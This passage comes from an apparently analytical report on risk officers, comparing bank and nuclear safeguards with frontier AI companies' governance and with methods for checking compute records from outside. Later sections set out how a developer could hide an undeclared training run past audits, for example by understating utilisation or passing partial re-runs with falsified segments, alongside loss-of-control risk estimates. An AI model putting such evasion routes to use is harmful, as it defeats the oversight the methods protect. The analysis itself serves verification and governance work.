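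Ellul and Yerramilli used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to examine whether banks match their controls to their risks or have lasting risk cultures. If banks matched their controls to their risks, those with the worst losses should have strengthened risk management most after the crisis. They did not, and their risk management scores were lower than other banks' over the next decade. This suggests that banks have lasting cultures, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the risk officer.

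Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of any part of its culture that never changes, but not of a change in mood, such as when frightened directors cut lending and promote the risk officer in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that other banks' reforms should affect a bank's later losses only through its own risk management. This is plausible but not certain, because banks of similar size may also share customers, competitors and regulators. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that shifting attitudes cannot explain the whole association, but accept that the effects of attitudes and risk management are very difficult to separate.

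Aebi and colleagues could not find a similar method for reporting lines and say that no valid one exists. But they measured governance before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused the reporting lines. They also adjusted for each bank's performance in 1998, a rough guide to its culture, and the result held among the 75 banks with data.

A later study of 157 large US banks is less encouraging. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin reported in the *American Sociological Review* in 2017 that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new and risky kinds of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. One of their explanations is that trading managers watched their own risk-taking less closely once someone else was officially responsible for it. AI researchers could react to a risk officer in the same way.

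In a 2021 working paper, René Stulz and colleagues found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable because its purpose is to keep risk at the level that suits the bank, not necessarily to lower it. This defence is weaker for a frontier AI company, because the level of risk that suits its shareholders may be too high for everyone else.

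### A vacant post at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors, failed on March 10, 2023. Its risk officer had stopped performing the role in April 2022 and left in October, according to Insurance Journal (2023), which cites the bank's filing. A successor took over in December, or in January according to Fortune (2023), so the bank had no permanent risk officer for eight or nine months. The post was well protected on paper. Fortune reports that the officer answered directly to a board risk committee, which had the power to hire, evaluate and dismiss the officer.

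The vacancy overlapped with a sharp rise in interest rates, from 0.25 to 4.5 per cent between March and December 2022. The rise reduced the value of the long-term bonds in which the bank had put much of its customers' money. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the bank removed its protection against rising rates just as they began to rise. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after. About 94 per cent of deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. The estimated loss to the federal deposit insurance fund was $16.1 billion.

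The Federal Reserve (2023) calls the failure of Silicon Valley Bank "a textbook case of mismanagement." It blames senior managers for failing to manage basic risks, the bank's board for not holding them accountable, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

The vacancy may have made a late rescue less likely, but many of the dangerous decisions came before it. The bank bought most of its bonds between 2018 and 2021, while its assets grew fourfold. In November 2021, months before the officer stepped back, supervisors warned about weak risk management of liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. On May 31, 2022, they demanded immediate attention to the board's effectiveness, internal audit and the whole risk management programme. A weak board could have caused both the losses and the long vacancy, so this case, like the statistical studies, leaves causation uncertain.

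The official account of Silicon Valley Bank's failure may also change. In March 2026 the central bank hired a third party to review the failure independently, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

### Risk officers at JPMorgan

JPMorgan Chase had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee in 2012, when traders in London lost about $6 billion. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* points out that the investment office that made the trades also had its own risk officer. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the Senate that the London office had misinformed senior management.

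Two reviews in early 2013, one by the bank's task force and one by a US Senate subcommittee, explained why these officers had not prevented the loss. According to the Senate report, the investment office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers often responded by raising the limit or disputing the measurement, and the trading continued.

In January the office also adopted a new model for estimating how much it might lose in a day, which cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million. The bank's task force found that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying figures by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller.

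An AI company could make both mistakes. A compute budget does little to limit use if a breach only triggers an email, which is why the scheduler in the earlier example withheld the extra chip time automatically. A new way of calculating utilisation could also hide an overrun, so the risk officer should approve such changes before anyone uses them.

### What banks have that AI companies lack

The bank studies were possible because banks produce a lot of data on losses. Listed banks have a share price every trading day, and Ellul and Yerramilli could follow 72 of them for up to 16 years. There are so few frontier AI companies that even if half of them appointed risk officers tomorrow, the sample would be too small for a similar comparison for many years. The harms that most worry the companies' critics are also too rare to count. Some of the companies have no public share price, and share prices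 would not reflect most of the harm to people outside the company.

Regulators also examine banks throughout the year. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to Silicon Valley Bank's parent company since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. A bank's risk officer can point to such findings when the chief executive resists a change. No regulator yet examines a frontier AI company this closely, so its officer would depend more on the board.

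Supervision alone was not enough. The Federal Reserve OIG notes that supervisors did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022. Staff told the Federal Reserve review that they felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting, which led to delays. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of supervision staff fell by 3 per cent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent. AI regulators with few staff would probably have similar trouble.

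### How a nuclear plant balances its books

Nuclear safeguards rest on physical measurement more than on reporting lines. A plant that handles plutonium or enriched uranium in loose form, such as powder or liquid, regularly measures everything it holds. It then calculates the material unaccounted for, known as MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the result would be zero. But scales and chemical tests are slightly inaccurate and some material sticks to pipes, so inspectors compare the result with the expected measurement error. The table shows one month at an invented plutonium plant. The standard error is how far each measurement typically is from the true value.

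| Item | Plutonium (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120.0 | 0.6 |
| Receipts | 200.0 | 0.8 |
| Shipments | 195.0 | 0.8 |
| Closing stock | 123.2 | 0.6 |
| Material unaccounted for | 1.8 | 1.4 |

If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares: √(0.36 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.36) ≈ 1.4 kg. Inspectors who accept one false alarm in every 20 months when no material is diverted would investigate any gap above 1.645 standard errors, or about 2.3 kg. The gap of 1.8 kg is below that level, and measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one month in ten.

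Material may be missing even when the gap is below the alarm level. This alarm has a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft of about 4.7 kg in a month. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a nuclear weapon, so the test is sensitive enough to detect a single large theft at this plant. Accounting is less reassuring at larger plants, even if their instruments are just as good. A plant ten times the size with the same percentage errors would reliably detect only thefts above about 47 kg, enough for more than five weapons.

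Adding up the gaps over several months helps to detect slow theft. A gap of 1.8 kg every month would total 21.6 kg after a year. The standard error for the year would be only about 4 kg, because random errors partly cancel and each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. Inspectors would certainly investigate. They might find a thief, or a scale for incoming material that reads 0.9 per cent too high, which would produce the same gap every month.

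The inspectors check the plant's figures by counting containers, reweighing some of them and sending samples to independent laboratories. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

A persistent gap of this kind built up at the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. In January 2003 Japan's science ministry announced that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. The shortfall was about 3 per cent of the total and, by the IAEA's measure, enough for about 25 weapons.

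A few months later the government published a revised account. It attributed about 106 kg to liquid waste and 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel, and calculated that another 29 kg had decayed into a different element, americium. It gave no specific explanation for the remaining 59 kg. The IAEA did not accuse Japan of diverting any of the material.

Much of the problem came from the starting figure. Nobody can weigh plutonium inside used fuel, so reactor operators calculate how much there should be, and the plant compares that figure with what it measures after dissolving the fuel. Small errors in the calculation accumulated over 25 years and looked like missing material. The late revision reduced the gap by more than two-thirds, but the remainder was still about seven times the amount the IAEA considers enough for a weapon.

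### Records that nobody can weigh again

An AI company could follow nuclear accounting by stating the expected error in its compute totals before anyone compares them, keeping a running total of unexplained gaps, and investigating any gap that always has the same sign. The Tokai case also shows the risk of comparing a calculated figure with a measured one. An auditor who compares model FLOP with hardware FLOP will likewise find a gap every month, even when nothing is wrong.

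The physical part of the method does not transfer to compute. Plutonium remains in its container, so another inspector can weigh it next year. The invented company's chips finished their pre-training run in April, and in May there is no stock of used FLOP to measure. Only the logs, the electricity bills and any saved copies of the model remain. If the company deletes or alters them, nobody can repeat the original measurement. An outside check therefore has to secure evidence while the chips are running, or recompute part of the work from saved files.

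Nuclear inspectors also look for a fixed quantity, because the amount of plutonium in a weapon depends on physics and changes little with new designs. The amount of computation needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, so a gap in the accounts that is tolerable this year may be too large in three years. The invented company's 50,000 chips, running all year at 40 per cent utilisation, would perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 5 per cent error in that total would be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the company's pre-training run and three times the European threshold.

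## What company documents and outside ratings show

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest post to a risk officer at a frontier AI company. The latest version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026, and makes the officer responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives reports of possible violations.

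The risk officer described earlier would do most of this but would not approve models. Anthropic's officer makes the final decision jointly with the chief executive, and is therefore responsible for the risk as well as for assessing it. That is a drawback for the reasons given earlier, but managers cannot easily ignore someone whose approval they need. The policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

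The officer's independence is doubtful. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Kaplan owned about 242 million Anthropic shares in September 2026. Both his job and his shares give him an interest in new models going ahead. But Kaplan knows the models far better than an outsider would, and researchers may be more willing to accept a refusal from him. The policy has no rules on who appoints, pays or dismisses the officer. It does let staff complain about the officer safely, because at least one board member must receive any such complaint.

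The officer can enforce only what Anthropic's policy contains, and the policy now sets fewer fixed limits. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that promise with conditional ones. Anthropic now commits to delay a very advanced model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if every competitor at that level has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In other cases, pausing is optional.

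Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The concern is reasonable, but the change makes the officer's decision depend on competitors' models and safeguards, which nobody at Anthropic can fully see.

### How a Risk Report reaches the board

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models, the safeguards, and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Company experts draft it, and colleagues check it for weak reasoning and missing evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a review by Claude, the company's model. The draft and the internal comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go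 ahead. They send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power over the board's membership.

The directors therefore usually learn of a decision after management has made it. They and the trust must approve a report only if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. A report that accepted a high risk purely because of the benefits would not need their approval.

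Other staff provide a partial check. At least 200 employees see the full report and can object if they think the public version hides something important. All staff with ordinary clearance could read it until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The board also gets a quarterly update on reports of possible violations. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

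Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions remove information readers would need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly explains much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the trust the power to request a review when one is not required.

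On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this claim on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Read literally, the policy requires outside review when a particular model meets the threshold, so Anthropic could announce that it had done so as a company without yet having to commission a review.

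### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, its board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, so the committee could receive an officer's reports independently of management. But the Responsible Scaling Policy assigns duties to the whole board and does not mention the committee.

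Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who comes from global health. Anthropic has also announced the appointments of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's working group on frontier models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, thezvi writes that the trust looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety in particular. Cuéllar's background is some evidence against that view.

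The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a release that management had approved, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them, and the release might happen before they could do either.

The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Kaplan has one of the seven votes on how to use this block, so he helps choose some of the people who would oversee him. In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Because the trust controls most board seats, Anthropic is exempt from the stock exchange's usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's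 sister, on that committee.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer, because it gives the decision to the chief executive and the officer. However, the policy is voluntary, and the board can amend it after consulting the trust. Anthropic deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that the company's compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used internally. If he is right, the officer's authority over those models depends mainly on a document that Anthropic can rewrite.

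### OpenAI's committee and advisory group

OpenAI has a stronger committee but no equivalent officer. Since October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. According to Stokel-Walker, an agreement with California's attorney general gives this committee explicit authority to demand changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

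Ordinary decisions start with an internal Safety Advisory Group, not the committee. The group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The group does much of a risk officer's analysis, but its recommendations go to the executive with the most to gain from a launch. In late 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its technical work on severe risks. That job resembles the head of safety research in the earlier design more than the risk officer.

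Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Another member, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

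Christiano's appointment gives the committee someone who can question a technical argument. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three, though he presents these as rough personal beliefs. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He adds that joining is not an endorsement of OpenAI's practices and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." But he is one member and would have to persuade the others before the committee could halt anything.

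The table shows the main posts and bodies at the two companies.

| Post or body | Who holds it | Who appoints them | Whom they report to | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan, named in October 2024 | No rule in the policy | No rule in the policy; sends decisions to the board and the trust | Development or release of a model, jointly with the chief executive |
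| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell | The board | The board | No separate power under the scaling policy |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) and other trustees | The trust | Nobody inside the company | Plans that rely heavily on a marginal-risk argument; can also replace most directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter (chair), Paul Christiano and others | The foundation's board | The foundation's board | Any model release |
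| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Employees | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive | Nothing; it makes recommendations |

Only the first of these resembles a risk officer. The two committees are more like a board risk committee, and the trust is more like a shareholder with unusual voting rights.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers have described less specific arrangements. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities went to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. A council can bring together several kinds of expertise, but no single member has to answer for a missed warning. Google DeepMind is also part of Alphabet, so any risk officer there would be several levels below Alphabet's board.

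Meta's framework from the same month left approval to a leadership team, after researchers and other reviewers assessed the model. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so even a strongly worded mandate for a risk officer would depend on his support.

xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, planned in its 2025 framework to name "risk owners" for particular dangers. Despite the similar title, a risk owner is not a risk officer, because owners belong to the first line of the three lines model.

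### A rating of twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison of what companies promise is the rating that SaferAI, a non-profit, first published in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria on how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement, so companies and other researchers can dispute particular judgements.

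Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
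| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers roles, committees and audits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while the science of measuring AI risk is still developing. Most companies could therefore improve their governance scores without waiting for new research.

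One governance criterion is whether a company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on it. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most of these frameworks do not identify which executive, if any, is supposed to challenge a launch.

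SaferAI took its standard from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which its own staff helped to write, so a company could score badly for preferring a different design. The rating covered only companies' frameworks, so it could understate OpenAI's power to halt releases through the Safety and Security Committee, which appears in its agreement with the attorney general. The rating also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so its score of 34 per cent is for a version that no longer applies.

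A high score would not show that an arrangement works. Stelling and colleagues measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that companies may not do what they have written. A company that describes a well-funded risk officer but overrules that person every month would score higher under the frameworks than a company that has no one with that title but has an executive who regularly stops launches.

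Company reports on their own progress have a similar weakness. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. The target date and the test were public, which makes this more informative than a vague promise, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Accounts of failure are somewhat more convincing, since a company has less reason to invent them. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others.

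### Compute as a trigger for tests

Early safety frameworks used growth in effective compute to decide when a company had to test its models again. Anthropic's original policy required tests after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months to catch improvements from post-training. If the invented company doubled its training computation while its methods became twice as efficient, its effective compute would grow fourfold and it would have to run the tests.

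The original policy also had a sixfold safety margin. Tests were supposed to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. Since the next tests came after a fourfold increase, a model that had just passed would be tested again before reaching the dangerous level, provided the estimates were right.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin and that its methods could not confidently predict such margins. The 2024 revision removed the margin and kept the fourfold trigger, but allowed six months of post-training improvements between full assessments instead of three. Anthropic said the three-month cycle had made teams test more often but less well.

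Anthropic's current policy has no compute trigger. Besides its regular Risk Reports, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already assessed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. OpenAI's first framework, a draft from December 2023, required tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Both companies dropped these multiples in their 2025 versions, with OpenAI instead listing the kinds of release that needed assessment and Google DeepMind calling for regular testing.

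The change has a technical justification, because effective compute is so hard to estimate, but it also makes outside checking harder. An auditor with the compute record could have tested a claim that effective compute had grown only threefold by examining the raw totals and then the efficiency estimate. There is no equivalent calculation for whether a model is "significantly more capable". A company could keep a compute multiple as a minimum, so that large growth always triggered tests, and use its own judgement to require additional tests.

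Computation still matters for Anthropic's threshold on automated research. In the policy's example, a threefold increase in computation and a threefold improvement in algorithms produce ninefold progress in a year. Twice that pace would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold progress. But a company could also reach 81-fold progress with little contribution from automation, by using 27 times as much computation with the same threefold improvement in algorithms. Anthropic has to rule out such explanations before it concludes that automation is responsible, and it needs good figures for its own computation to do so.

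Once the threshold is met, Anthropic also plans under the policy to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. These logs are the closest thing in the policy to a compute record. They would probably cover large training runs, but the policy does not require them to include FLOP, a parent checkpoint or a person responsible.

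### What companies disclose about training computation

Outsiders see very little of the computation itself. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not require Risk Reports to give a FLOP total for any model. External reviewers can see almost everything in the full report, but they are not allowed to publish proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. A reviewer who knew the number of parameters and tokens could estimate the total training FLOP with the formula given earlier, but could not publish those two numbers.

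Anthropic's prospectus lists about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing, according to thezvi. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler assumed, that would pay for more than 11,000 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the commitments also have to cover serving customers, and the total does not show how much will go to training, let alone to any one model. OpenAI's published perplexity scores cover individual models but do not include the computation used to train them.

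Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions also cover forecasts for future models, although the company declared the research threshold met because of expected progress. Readers therefore cannot check that conclusion.

Some outsiders may soon see more. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have employee-like access. If the terms of that access include the logs, an evaluator could compare them with what staff say about a run.

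### The White House Accord and its timetable

The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. On December 3, the companies and members of the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for each layer, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

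| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by December 31, 2026 |
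| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure problems are fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The layers resemble the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The internal team could do the work of a risk officer's department or internal audit, depending on where the company puts it. If the head of research manages the team, it will be checking its own manager's work. The accord calls for the team to report to the board committee, which helps, but it does not require a single executive to lead the team or protect anyone from dismissal. The accord also does not separately require companies to record computation, although a company could hardly monitor models throughout training without knowing which runs were under way.

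Anthropic already has a board committee that could take on the fourth layer. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not to the commercial company that trains the models, so OpenAI may have to either explain why this committee counts as a committee of the company's board or set up a new one.

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are in place, so an auditor may begin work without an agreed test of whether a control is good enough. Starting early could be useful if the auditor helps find gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging controls that follow its own advice. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, and the companies have agreed only to "aim" for the board meetings by the end of January.

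## Experiments on checking compute records from outside

An auditor who sees only a company's own compute record can check that its figures agree with one another, but not that they are true. Checking their truth takes evidence from another source, such as a cloud provider's bills, the electricity supply or a repeat of the work. Researchers have proposed several ways to collect such evidence but have tested only a few, mostly on a single chip or in simulation.

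### The balance for one data centre

In compute reconciliation, the inspector establishes which chips exist, estimates their total computation, adds up the declared uses, tests a sample of the declarations and examines any computation not accounted for.

At a hypothetical site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, an inspector can confirm the number of chips by comparing delivery records with a count on site. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start this immediately, using cameras to show whether any chips leave. A more advanced option is a chip that proves its rough location by how quickly it answers servers around the world. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

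Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, the site performs:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If this estimate is accurate to within 5 per cent, it could be wrong by about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in either direction. The table compares it with the company's declared uses.

| Item | Hardware FLOP |
|---|---|
| Estimated total | 311 × 10²⁴ |
| Pre-training | 150 × 10²⁴ |
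| Reinforcement learning | 60 × 10²⁴ |
| Inference for customers | 70 × 10²⁴ |
| Experiments | 25 × 10²⁴ |
| Remainder | 6 × 10²⁴ |

The remainder is smaller than the possible error, so the true figure could be anything from zero to about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The balance alone could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁵, the European threshold. If a company had ten such sites, all with errors of 5 per cent in the same direction, 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP could go unexplained.

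Every figure in the table has to be in hardware FLOP, because the estimated total covers everything the chips did. If the engineers used full recomputation in pre-training but entered only the model FLOP, that entry would fall to 112.5 × 10²⁴ and the remainder would rise to 43.5 × 10²⁴. The inspector would then suspect a hidden run four times the size of the European threshold, even though most of the gap was recomputation. It would be worse for the inspector to accept recomputation as an explanation without seeing the settings, because they could then overlook a real hidden run of almost the same size.

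A remainder might have an innocent cause, such as failed jobs that nobody logged, hardware tests or a wrong utilisation figure. To check for these, the inspector needs the job scheduler's logs for the chips and hours in question.

A company can also reduce the amount of computation it has to reconcile by limiting the connections between groups of chips, an approach that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as especially promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an outside link that is fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for large-scale training. If the invented company limited 60,000 of its chips in this way, the other 40,000 would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the quarter. A 5 per cent error would then be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, small enough to rule out a hidden training run of 10²⁵ FLOP if the remainder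 were close to zero. The limited chips could still generate synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning, so the company would have to declare that work separately.

### Cloud providers' logs

When a company rents its chips, the cloud provider already has an allocation log that the company cannot edit. An auditor can get this log directly from the provider and match each reservation to an entry in the company's compute record.

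This comparison uses chip-hours, so it doesn't require an estimate of FLOP. The invented site has 216 million chip-hours in the quarter. If 2 per cent of them don't match any entry, they could have supplied about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, which is too little for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The result appears more precise than the balance in FLOP, but it holds only if each declared job needed all the time it occupied. If the company reports 40 per cent utilisation when its software reaches 50 per cent, the declared work takes 72 days instead of 90. The company could use the other 18 days for a hidden run of 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the records would still account for every chip-hour. To rule this out, an auditor has to know how fast each job could have run on its cluster. Baker and colleagues list that estimate among the unsolved technical problems.

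The provider normally can't see which model its customer is training, so the company has to list the provider's reservation number in each entry of its compute record to link the provider's logs to a model. A provider may own a stake in its customer, and a developer that owns its data centres has no independent provider. In those cases the auditor would have to rely on equipment suppliers, electricity bills and sensors. No public audit of a frontier company appears to have compared its compute record with a provider's logs.

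### Re-running part of a job

An inspector can check what a training job was by repeating a small part of it. The company provides a checkpoint, the data the job used next and the settings. The inspector runs the job from that checkpoint to the next one and compares the result with the company's saved copy.

The company must not be able to prepare its answer after learning which part the inspector has chosen. It can prove that it didn't by using hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. Changing even one bit of a file changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. If the company hands over the hash of each checkpoint during training, it can't substitute another checkpoint later, and the model stays secret.

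The inspector needs only a small number of samples. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP that the company has entered under false descriptions is 3.2 per cent of the invented site's total. If the inspector picks segments at random, in proportion to their computation, 92 of them give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. With segments of 10²² FLOP, re-running 92 takes about 0.3 per cent of the site's quarterly computation. A separate cluster of 1,000 similar chips could do it in 27 days. Re-running the segments would also show roughly how fast each job should run, which helps with the utilisation problem.

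This calculation assumes that a false segment always fails the test. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. Honest segments may also fail to match exactly, because chips round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. The inspector therefore has to allow some difference, which also gives a dishonest company some room to falsify its records.

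The largest practical obstacle is finding a cluster for the work that both the company and the inspector trust. The company will not send its model to a cluster that might leak it, and the inspector will not trust one that the company controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### Fingerprints of network traffic

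*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on each link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves and gives the verifier only the hashes, while the company stores the original prompts and outputs. The verifier can later choose a hash and ask the company to send the matching material to a secure facility. If re-running the model there produces the same hash, the declared work took place.

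The gateway is meant to make it impractical to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it does not stop the work itself. It also suits inference better than training, because a training cluster exchanges most of its data internally. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept traffic between chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.

The gateway's main advantage is that the company and the verifier don't have to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters divide the light in a fibre so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. The company can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the company has not altered them.

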